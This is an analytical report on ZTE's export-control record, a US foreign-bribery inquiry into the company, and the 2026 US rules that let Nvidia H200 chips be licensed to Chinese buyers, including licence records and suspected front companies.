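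Kinkeade partly agreed with Rice. He wrote that ZTE had "made strides" since 2017, when its export compliance programme was practically "nonexistent", and he counted the improvement in its favour. He also summed up ZTE's compliance record in one word, "sometimes". These remarks are compatible because ZTE could have greatly improved its export screening and still broken the law in other areas. The two violations that the court is known to have found concerned false statements and visas.

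BIS has not activated the suspended denial order since 2018, and no US agency appears to have publicly accused ZTE of illegal exports made after January 2016. This is some evidence that the company stopped. Large shipments of American goods to Iran would have been difficult to hide from two teams with access to ZTE's records, though ZTE deceived its own lawyers and forensic accountants in 2016. But BIS has wide discretion over whether to act on a breach, and it learned in 2018 that the president might overrule it if it did. It could also have found small violations and dealt with them privately.

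The public record shows at most that ZTE went from almost no export compliance to a serious programme, which a monitor and a judge both considered an improvement. BIS and the coordinator may know how well the programme works, but outsiders cannot verify it.

### The foreign-bribery inquiry

On 10 December 2025 Reuters reported that ZTE might pay the US government more than $1 billion to settle allegations of foreign bribery (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025, *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*). The report cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said the figure could be $2 billion or more. The amount would depend partly on how much ZTE had gained from the contracts it allegedly won through bribes.

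The investigation concerns the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids giving foreign officials anything of value to obtain business. The Justice Department suspects bribery in ZTE's deals in South America, where one source mentioned Venezuela, and was also looking at other regions. One source said the most recent act of bribery the department had found took place in 2018, and the other described the possible charge as criminal conspiracy.

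In 2015 the ethics council of Norway's government pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, had already linked ZTE to corruption allegations in 18 countries. Ten of those countries had opened investigations, which covered 1998 to 2014. The council said all the cases involved paying public officials to secure contracts, with suspected bribes ranging from several million to tens of millions of dollars. It recommended that the fund exclude ZTE.

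The day after the Reuters report, ZTE confirmed that it was in "ongoing communication" with the Justice Department. It said it opposed all corruption and would defend its rights by legal means. Caixin's *ZTE Faces Renewed U.S. Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025) also reported that ZTE said its operations were normal. ZTE's Hong Kong shares fell by more than 12% and its Shenzhen shares by 10%, that exchange's daily limit.

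Investors had good reason to worry about the fine alone. ZTE's profit fell from $1.16 billion in 2024 to about $0.8 billion in 2025, so a $1 billion penalty would exceed its 2025 profit. A $2 billion penalty would exceed everything ZTE has paid over its exports to Iran and North Korea and its false statements.

#### The link to the suspended denial order

Action by BIS could harm ZTE more than the fine. One of Freifeld and Lynch's sources said the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts as the Justice Department and considering whether ZTE had broken the 2018 settlement. If it had, BIS could activate the suspended denial order. The Commerce Department would not confirm or deny any investigation.

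It is unclear which term of the settlement ZTE might have broken. Bribing an official in Venezuela is a crime under American law, but it is not in itself an export violation. BIS might have a stronger case if ZTE had misled it or the coordinator about the payments, or if American goods sold under the corrupt contracts had been exported with false paperwork. Most of the alleged conduct must also have come before the settlement, which took effect in June 2018, because the last known act of bribery happened at some point that year.

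Any bribery in 2018 would have taken place while ZTE was on criminal probation in the court case that ended in 2022. Stanton's job was to check export controls, so he may well have had no reason to examine how ZTE won contracts in South America. If Kinkeade had known of such payments in time, he could have treated them as another violation, but his power to do so has almost certainly lapsed.

Prosecutors normally have five years to charge a crime of this kind, so a case about conduct that ended in 2018 would probably be possible only if ZTE agreed to extend the limit or a court paused it while prosecutors sought evidence abroad. Companies often agree to extensions while they negotiate, as ZTE did with OFAC in the Iranian case. ZTE has a strong reason to cooperate even if the criminal case has weaknesses, because it could face a ban.

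Both of Freifeld and Lynch's sources said the Chinese government would have to approve any settlement. The inquiry could therefore become part of wider bargaining between the United States and China, as the ban did in 2018. The Chinese embassy in Washington said only that it did not know the details and that China requires its companies to obey local laws abroad.

#### No announced outcome by July 2026

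Neither ZTE nor the Justice Department appears to have announced a settlement or charges in the bribery inquiry by mid-July 2026. The department was bringing few foreign-bribery cases at the time. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) describes a slow second quarter in which the department focused mainly on individuals. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) notes that the department was still enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act but was also trying to drop some prominent prosecutions from before President Trump's second term.

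The delay is weak evidence that the department had lost interest in ZTE, because negotiations of this size can take years and this one needed agreement from two governments. But if Reuters' account of July 2026 is right, BIS licensed chips for ZTE while a bribery inquiry that might have led to a new ban was apparently unresolved.

### ZTE's legal position in July 2026

In July 2026, ZTE could buy American goods on the same terms as other Chinese companies not on the Entity List. The suspended denial order was still in force, since BIS does not appear to have ended it early, and in December 2025 Freifeld and Lynch described the 2018 agreement behind it as still binding. The coordinator's post also lasts until 2028, whether or not Howard still holds it.

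#### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

ZTE was not on the list of "Chinese military companies" that the Pentagon published in June 2026. Section 1260H, the law behind the list, covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and that belong to, or have certain ties with, the Chinese armed forces or the state bodies that support them. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. ZTE is also not among the ten companies that the department was removing from its previous list, of January 2025, so it cannot have been on that list.

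The notice does not explain why the Pentagon left any company out. Officials may have thought ZTE's links to the military were not close enough, although they listed Tencent for an unspecified "indirect" affiliation with the Chinese army. Or ZTE may no longer have had enough business in the United States to qualify, since it deregistered two American subsidiaries in 2025. Its absence from the list does not mean the Pentagon found that it has no military ties. The missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation is on the list and indirectly owns part of ZTE, though only about 3%.

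Being on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies would not by itself have stopped American companies from exporting chips to ZTE. Stan (2026) explained in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* that the Pentagon has been unable to award contracts to listed companies since 30 June 2026, but that the list brings no immediate sanctions. Alibaba and Tencent are both listed, and both had permission to buy H200s before ZTE did, according to Ferreira (2026) in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200 AI*.

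#### The bans on ZTE equipment

The restrictions on what ZTE can sell in the United States are much tighter. In May 2018, during the denial order, the Pentagon stopped shops on military bases from selling ZTE phones. That August, Congress went further with Section 889 of the annual defence act, which from 2019 barred federal agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on ZTE components for any substantial or essential function. Since 2020, the law has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment, even if they use it only for non-government work. The law allows some exceptions and waivers.

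In June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and internet networks, designated ZTE a threat to national security, which barred phone companies from spending federal subsidies on its equipment. Many of the companies affected were small rural operators that had chosen Chinese equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set aside billions of dollars to help them remove and replace it. In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new ZTE communications equipment. Radio equipment generally needs that approval before anyone can import or sell it, so the decision closed most of the American market to ZTE's future products. The FCC did not withdraw its approval of older models at that point.

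#### Why ZTE can buy what it cannot sell

The restrictions on ZTE equipment in American networks and the controls on exports to ZTE address different risks. If an American phone company installs a ZTE router, officials worry that ZTE or the Chinese government could use it to intercept traffic or shut down part of the network. That risk would exist even if the router contained no American parts and ZTE had never broken an export law. When an American company ships a chip to ZTE in Shenzhen, officials worry about how ZTE will use it and whether ZTE will pass it on to Iran, the Chinese military or another buyer that should not have it.

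Different agencies therefore apply different tests. The FCC and the procurement rules restrict equipment according to whether a company's products are safe to have in the United States, and they always treat ZTE's as unsafe. BIS judges each export separately, so it can allow an ordinary phone chip and refuse a more advanced one. Neither agency's decision binds the other. Huawei has been shut out of American networks and on the Entity List since 2019, whereas ZTE has faced only the first kind of restriction since July 2018.

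There are also practical reasons to keep the two apart. American chipmakers earn money from sales to ZTE, while a ban on ZTE's equipment costs them little. Exports also give BIS its influence over the company. The suspended denial order and the coordinator's access to ZTE's records depend on ZTE needing American parts. If ZTE stopped buying them, it would have much less reason to accept either.

That reasoning works best for ordinary components, where the main risk is that ZTE will send them to the wrong country. It is less reassuring for AI chips, which could be useful to the Chinese military without leaving China.

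## How the US came to allow H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell a chip as fast as the H200 to any buyer in China, so ZTE's record of violations hardly mattered. President Donald Trump announced a change to this policy on 8 December 2025, and BIS put it into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026.

### The chip controls of 2022–2025

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting AI chip exports to every buyer in China based on the chips' speed. It had previously relied mainly on restrictions aimed at particular buyers, such as Huawei, or particular uses. In a 2024 rule that discussed the 2022 controls, BIS listed electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance among the uses that concerned it.

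The 2022 controls covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both tests, so Nvidia slowed their connections to other chips and sold the resulting versions to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. On 17 November 2023 it first required a licence to send such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In the same round of restrictions, BIS added 13 Chinese chip developers to the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

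Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with fast memory but arithmetic slow enough to escape the 2023 controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The administration changed its mind in July. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Nvidia Gets Conditional Greenlight to Sell AI Chip to China*.

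The 15% deal had two legal problems. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Later that August, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation to implement the deal. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

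The administration was also loosening controls elsewhere. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The H200 decision nonetheless went against the long-term trend since 2022, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes as one of expanding controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

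### Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025

Trump announced the decision on social media, as he had announced ZTE's reprieve in 2018, and both times he mentioned China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump (2025) wrote that he had told Xi that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, that Xi had "responded positively", and that 25% would go to the United States. He did not say what the 25% would be a share of, or how the government would collect it.

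The announcement followed weeks of discussion with advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). EyeShenzhen's *Trump OKs sales of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China* (2025) reported that Trump said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. The approval did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or the Rubin generation due after them.

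Trump blamed the Biden administration for making American companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. He presumably meant chips such as the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. The H200 belongs to the same generation, Hopper, and was the first Hopper chip Nvidia could sell to China unmodified under the controls, according to Yang (2025) in *Trump Tells Xi US Will Ship Nvidia H200 Chips to 'Approved Customers'*.

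### How fast the H200 is

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Longer numbers take more work, so multiplying by length puts different kinds of operation on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

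Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes that the chip can skip some of the multiplications because they involve zeros. US rules ignore this shortcut, and without it the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion:

1,979 × 8 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The same calculation for other chips, using their makers' specifications, gives approximately these results:

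| Chip or limit | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| 2023 threshold | 600 | 4,800 | none |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| January 2026 limit | 2,625 | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

By this measure, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 and 3.3 times the 2023 threshold, but less than half as fast as the B200. AMD's MI325X falls just below the 2026 limit, so BIS probably chose the limit to fit existing products.

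For some work, the H200's advantage over the H20 is smaller than its TPP suggests. Memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, often limits how fast the chip can run a finished AI model, and the H200's is only 20% higher than the H20's. Training a new model depends more on arithmetic, so the H200's advantage there is much larger.

The January 2026 rule kept the 2023 threshold, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more still needs a licence for export to China. BIS changed how it judges licence applications, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000.

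### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2026, without asking for public comment beforehand, which export control law allows. To get case-by-case review under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must meet these conditions:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
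- The exports will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- The total exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what customers in the United States have received for use there.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before it leaves.
- The buyer has physical security and checks its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.
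- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale.

An exporter that does not certify all this, or commit to doing so before it ships, faces the old presumption of denial. Certification does not guarantee approval, because BIS and the other agencies still decide each case. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

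The supply condition is very strict if BIS applies it literally. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for both the H200 and the newer chips that American customers want, so a factory line making new H200s for China could often be making chips for American customers instead. Nvidia could more easily meet the condition with chips it had already made, or when American buyers could get all they ordered.

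The volume cap is based on sales to American customers from the chip's launch up to the date of the application. As a hypothetical example, if Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to 500,000 to China. BIS states the cap in numbers of chips in its introduction to the rule, but the regulation itself uses combined TPP. Both methods give the same limit for the H200 alone, because every H200 has the same TPP.

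The cap is half of a model's American sales, so a chip that Nvidia made only for China would have a cap of zero. Exporters therefore cannot use this route for another China-only chip like the H20. The cap is weaker than it sounds because it applies to each model separately, so AMD's exports do not use up Nvidia's allowance.

#### Testing and customer checks

The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, and must confirm that the chips' processing speed, memory and connections do not exceed what the exporter declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that the testing would also verify "security", but the regulation sets no separate security test. The laboratory can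 detect a chip that is faster than the exporter declared, but it cannot determine how the buyer will use it.

Under the customer checks, if the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The buyer also needs BIS's agreement to pass the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers the model has learned) to anyone not disclosed in the licence application.

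Nvidia has to get most of this information from the buyer. BIS promised to check the certifications "routinely", but checking how a data centre in China uses its chips is much harder than testing a chip in an American laboratory. ZTE's history shows the risk of relying on written commitments. Its 2013 contract with Far East Cable required compliance with American export law, but the two companies used the contract to send American goods to Iran.

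The ban on Entity List companies excludes Huawei but not ZTE, which came off the list in 2017. ZTE's suspended denial order does not disqualify it either.

#### Only shipments from the United States

BIS changed its policy only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) pointed out that re-exports, shipments from other countries and transfers within China remained under a presumption of denial. Shipments to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia also stayed under that presumption, so the company could more easily get a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than in Kuala Lumpur.

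BIS would presumptively refuse to let Nvidia ship an H200 directly from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to Shenzhen, because that would be an export from abroad. If Nvidia first brings the chip to the United States for testing, BIS will consider the export case by case. Bringing the chip through the United States also lets the US government tax it.

### How the government collects its 25%

Trump signed a proclamation on 14 January, the day after BIS announced its rule. It put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, starting on 15 January, when BIS's rule also took effect. For a chip worth $20,000 (again an invented figure), the process would go like this:

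1. Nvidia brings the chip from Taiwan into the United States and pays $5,000 in tariff.
2. The laboratory tests a sample from the batch.
3. Nvidia exports the chip to the Chinese customer under its BIS licence.

The tariff does not apply to chips for large American data centres, or for repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry or public bodies in the United States. Chips due to be re-exported are not exempt. American customs law often refunds the duty on re-exported goods, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain advanced* describes the result as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

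The proclamation identifies the chips by two narrow performance ranges. One covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, which fits the H200. The other fits the MI325X. Nvidia's older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, so it seems to fall within BIS's limits for case-by-case review but outside the tariff.

Nvidia confirmed in February 2026 that its first H200 licence, which covered a small number of chips, required inspection in the United States and a 25% duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Nvidia can try to recover the duty by charging its Chinese customers more.

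### Whether the tariff is an export tax

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 November 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal said the arrangement "appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system" (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Wyden and Neal are the senior Democrats on the two congressional committees responsible for taxes and tariffs. They asked Lutnick to preserve all records of the tariff and of Nvidia's licences.

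The relevant clause of the Constitution reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied it strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), all nine justices agreed that the government could not collect a harbour tax on exports.

Wyden and Neal also argue that Trump misused Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the law behind the tariff. Congress wrote it to let presidents act against imports that threaten national security, but Wyden and Neal say Trump used it to take a share of exports that pose such a threat.

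The administration does not appear to have answered the letter directly, but it had set out its legal reasoning in the proclamation. It argued that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that this dependence on foreign supplies is a security risk. It said imports of AI chips add to the threat when they do not help build the American technology supply chain. On this view, the tariff is an ordinary import duty that encourages manufacturing in the United States, and what happens to the chips afterwards is a separate matter for BIS.

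The tariff's design gives this defence some support. Nvidia owes the duty when the chips arrive in the US, whether or not it later exports them. The duty can in principle also apply to chips that stay there, because the exemption for data centres covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established company importing H200s for a smaller private data centre might have to pay.

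The security reasoning is much less convincing. The chips that American data centres run on make the United States more dependent on Taiwan, but the proclamation exempts most of them. It taxes chips that pass briefly through an American laboratory on their way to Shenzhen, which do not add to that dependence. BIS also required the import that triggers the tariff, and Trump had announced the 25% as part of the permission to export five weeks before he signed the proclamation. In substance the government is charging for exports, although a court might still treat the charge as an import tariff because that is its legal form. Courts have usually accepted a president's judgement of what threatens national security under Section 232. Nvidia has the most obvious right to sue because it pays the duty, but it wanted the sales that came with it.

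### The arguments for and against selling the H200

The government's main argument was that sales would help the American technology industry. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's release that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip by then, so American companies could still buy newer technology than China could. Trump also cited jobs, manufacturing and revenue for taxpayers.

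Nvidia told the Associated Press that selling to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department "strikes a thoughtful balance". Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. Programmers write AI software for particular chips, and Nvidia's strongest protection against competitors is that so much of the world's AI software runs on its chips. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have to write for Huawei's. Huawei then earns money to improve its chips and may later sell them abroad.

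The case against the sales is that computing power is one of the main things Chinese AI developers lack. American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment make it hard for Chinese factories to produce enough good chips. H200s would let Chinese companies train better models and run more of them. A group of Democratic senators warned that the chips could help China strengthen its military, economy and manufacturing, and carry out more effective cyberattacks on the United States. The ban on military use only partly addresses the military risk, because the army can later use a model that a company trained on H200s for commercial purposes.

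Much of the disagreement is about whether H200s replace Chinese chips or add to them. Nvidia's argument works if Chinese companies buy H200s instead of Huawei's chips, since Huawei then loses customers and China gains little computing power overall. But a developer that is short of chips will buy both. The security case against the sales is therefore stronger while Chinese supply falls short of demand, because most H200s are then likely to add to China's total computing power, and Huawei can still sell everything it makes.

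The Chinese government's behaviour also weakened Nvidia's argument. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that China had refused most H200 deliveries. It cited Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, who says Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. American sales cannot keep China dependent if its government is determined to end that dependence. The refusals also reduced the security risk by limiting the number of chips China received.

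A possible reply to the security case is that Chinese companies could already rent better chips abroad. Technopolis News says every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and a lawyer it cites thinks some of that training may have happened in data centres outside China. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict this in November 2026 by requiring a licence for advanced chips that the supplier knows will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the aim was to stop companies using remote computing to get round existing restrictions.

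Wyden and Neal doubted that the administration had weighed these arguments on their merits. They wrote after press reports that US intelligence officials had identified an executive close to Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset, and that Trump had been briefed before he approved the sales. They also said that Huang and Nvidia had directed at least $26 million towards Trump's personal priorities, such as a new White House ballroom. These claims are a reason to investigate the decision, but they do not show that the money or the relationship caused it. Nvidia's commercial argument was public long before December 2025, and Trump had already accepted a similar one for the H20.

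Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China in November 2026, although it still had US approval, according to Betz (2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive, told investors that the company's forecasts no longer included revenue from these shipments, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

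## What ZTE was licensed to buy, and what was shipped

Reuters reported on 14 July 2026 that the US government had cleared ZTE Kangxun, the unit that buys ZTE's parts, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. No public evidence shows that ZTE has received any. Most of the chips that BIS approved for other Chinese companies do not seem to have reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government restricted imports.

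### The Reuters report of 14 July 2026

Reuters, citing documents and two people familiar with the matter, reported that ZTE Kangxun and the server maker Maginfra had permission to buy H200s. It also reported that Zhuhai Hengqin Yunxiang Zhisheng Network Technology, a subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft, had clearance to use some AMD chips that compete with the H200. The article, which The Standard carried in Hong Kong, described the three companies as "among the latest entities" to win approval. The previously known buyers were China's largest internet groups and some big electronics distributors.

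Nobody confirmed the story on the record. ZTE, Maginfra, Kingsoft, Nvidia, AMD and China's Ministry of Commerce did not respond to Reuters, and BIS did not reply immediately. Licence records that a congressional committee released in November have since supported part of the story, because they list Maginfra on several Nvidia applications. They make the claim about ZTE more credible but do not confirm it.

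Reuters did not say when BIS approved the sale to ZTE, how many chips it covers, what conditions apply or who will use them. The end user is the most important of these gaps. A US licence application can name three different companies as purchaser, intermediary and end user. Reuters wrote that ZTE Kangxun and Maginfra could "purchase" chips and that the Kingsoft unit could "use" them, which may reflect different roles in the documents. But it also described Alibaba and Tencent as cleared "to buy", so the wording is only weak evidence of this.

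If BIS approved the sale under its January 2026 rule, the rule's standard conditions on testing, military use and customer checks apply. It is not known whether BIS added other conditions because of ZTE's record.

### The approvals of spring 2026

Reuters had reported in May that the Commerce Department had cleared around 10 Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. None had received any. Each company could reportedly buy up to 75,000 chips. Officials had been discussing that limit since at least early March, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026), and AMD's equivalent chips would have counted towards it.

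The approvals probably came before 14 May, the date given in The Deep Dive's *China Is Building a World Without Nvidia*. A BIS summary dated 11 May already covers 21 approved applications, so 14 May is more likely when the news came out. That was the first day of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and approving the applications that day would have looked like a gift to the host. BIS could still have had the summit in mind when it approved them.

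### The released licence records

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the BIS summary and other licensing records on 19 November 2026, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives totals of 3.4 million chips requested for China and more than 879,000 approved. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, gives the exact figures and the numbers for four buyers. The figures cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026.

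| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |
| Total approved | 879,868 | 100% |
| Total requested | 3,444,160 | |

BIS therefore approved about a quarter of what companies asked for. Applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the 3.4 million requested is a poor measure of Chinese demand. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the policy, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Tencent's approved total was about a third of that, but still twice the reported ceiling of 75,000. BIS may have applied the limit to each subsidiary separately, or the limit may have been looser than the press understood.

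The committee highlighted the four companies in the table because they are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. That criticism is weaker for some than for others, because the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law.

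#### ZTE and the records

ZTE was not one of the four companies, but this means little because ZTE is not on the Pentagon's list. A second-hand transcription of the BIS table is more informative, and it does not list ZTE as a buyer.

One way to reconcile that with Reuters' report is that BIS may have approved ZTE after 11 May, which would fit Reuters' description of ZTE in July as one of the latest companies to be cleared. BIS seems to have kept approving sales after the summary. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that roughly two dozen Chinese companies had clearance to buy or handle H200s by November. It also puts BYD's allowance in the tens of thousands, compared with 4,000 in the May records.

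The other possibility is that ZTE Kangxun appears in the applications in a different role, for example as the server builder. Reuters described Maginfra as a purchaser, but in the records it is one of several firms that Nvidia proposed to involve in sales to other Chinese companies. ZTE also makes servers. It is unclear from the public evidence which explanation is right. The difference matters because a ZTE that bought the chips for its own use would gain computing power for its AI work, while as a server builder it would earn a margin and pass the chips on.

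### Maginfra and New Matrix

Two of the companies that BIS cleared to handle H200s are hard to find. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that Maginfra's office in China appeared to be unused. In November it reported on New Matrix, which had US permission to assemble H200s into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish edition of that article, describes New Matrix's registered address in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing as a hollow grey shell, with wires hanging where the lights should be. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it.

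New Matrix was 17 months old at the time. Its website showed no employees, job vacancies or company history, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

An empty office proves little by itself, since a young company can register an address in a new building and work elsewhere. The ownership and staffing records are stronger evidence. Chinese corporate filings tie two of New Matrix's main owners to businesses linked with Wise Road, an investment firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a large server maker that has been on the Entity List since 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026) says Maginfra and Inspur share patents and personnel, which is hard to put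 down to coincidence. But no US agency has publicly found that New Matrix or Maginfra is a front.

The January rule bars any company on the Entity List from taking part in an H200 sale, and BIS enforces that bar partly by checking the names on the application. If Maginfra were Inspur under another name, the licence would let a listed company take part. ZTE used the same weakness in 2014, when it put Far East Cable's name on its shipments to Iran, although those goods were leaving China.

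Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix to facilitate H200 sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). That would explain why one little-known firm appears on several applications. It also means the chips passing through New Matrix or Maginfra may mostly have been intended for well-known internet companies. The request could be innocent, since large buyers often have preferred server suppliers, but a buyer that wanted to keep using Inspur would have asked for the same thing.

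The Times also found that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers.

### The dispute over vetting

Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, said she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing "the due diligence needed" to make sure buyers followed the licence terms. In *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, Tom's Hardware quoted her and asked whether Commerce was rubber-stamping applications.

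The records are some evidence against that, since BIS approved only a quarter of the chips requested. But BIS could have strictly limited the number of chips and still done a poor job of checking who would get them.

Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). A boss might reasonably do this to reduce a long backlog, but it is more worrying when staff have to work out who owns a company that is barely a year old.

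Teter also said in the interview that Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. By his account, he showed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and they sent back edits. He combined the edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies.

The committee's headline was that Chinese military companies had "helped write" the conditions. That may be too strong, because the committee did not say whether BIS accepted any of the edits. Agencies often ask companies whether a proposed requirement is workable, and a condition that no buyer can meet amounts to a ban. But BIS had issued the January rule without asking for public comment, so Chinese buyers apparently could comment privately when American critics of the sales could not. The buyers also stood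 to gain from weaker checks. The committee is investigating Nvidia and published a summary of the interview, so some context may be missing.

#### The replies of Commerce and Nvidia

A BIS spokesman told the Times that the bureau carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. After the committee released the records, the Commerce Department said its licensing followed the January rule, which made applicants meet significant extra security requirements before BIS would consider their applications case by case.

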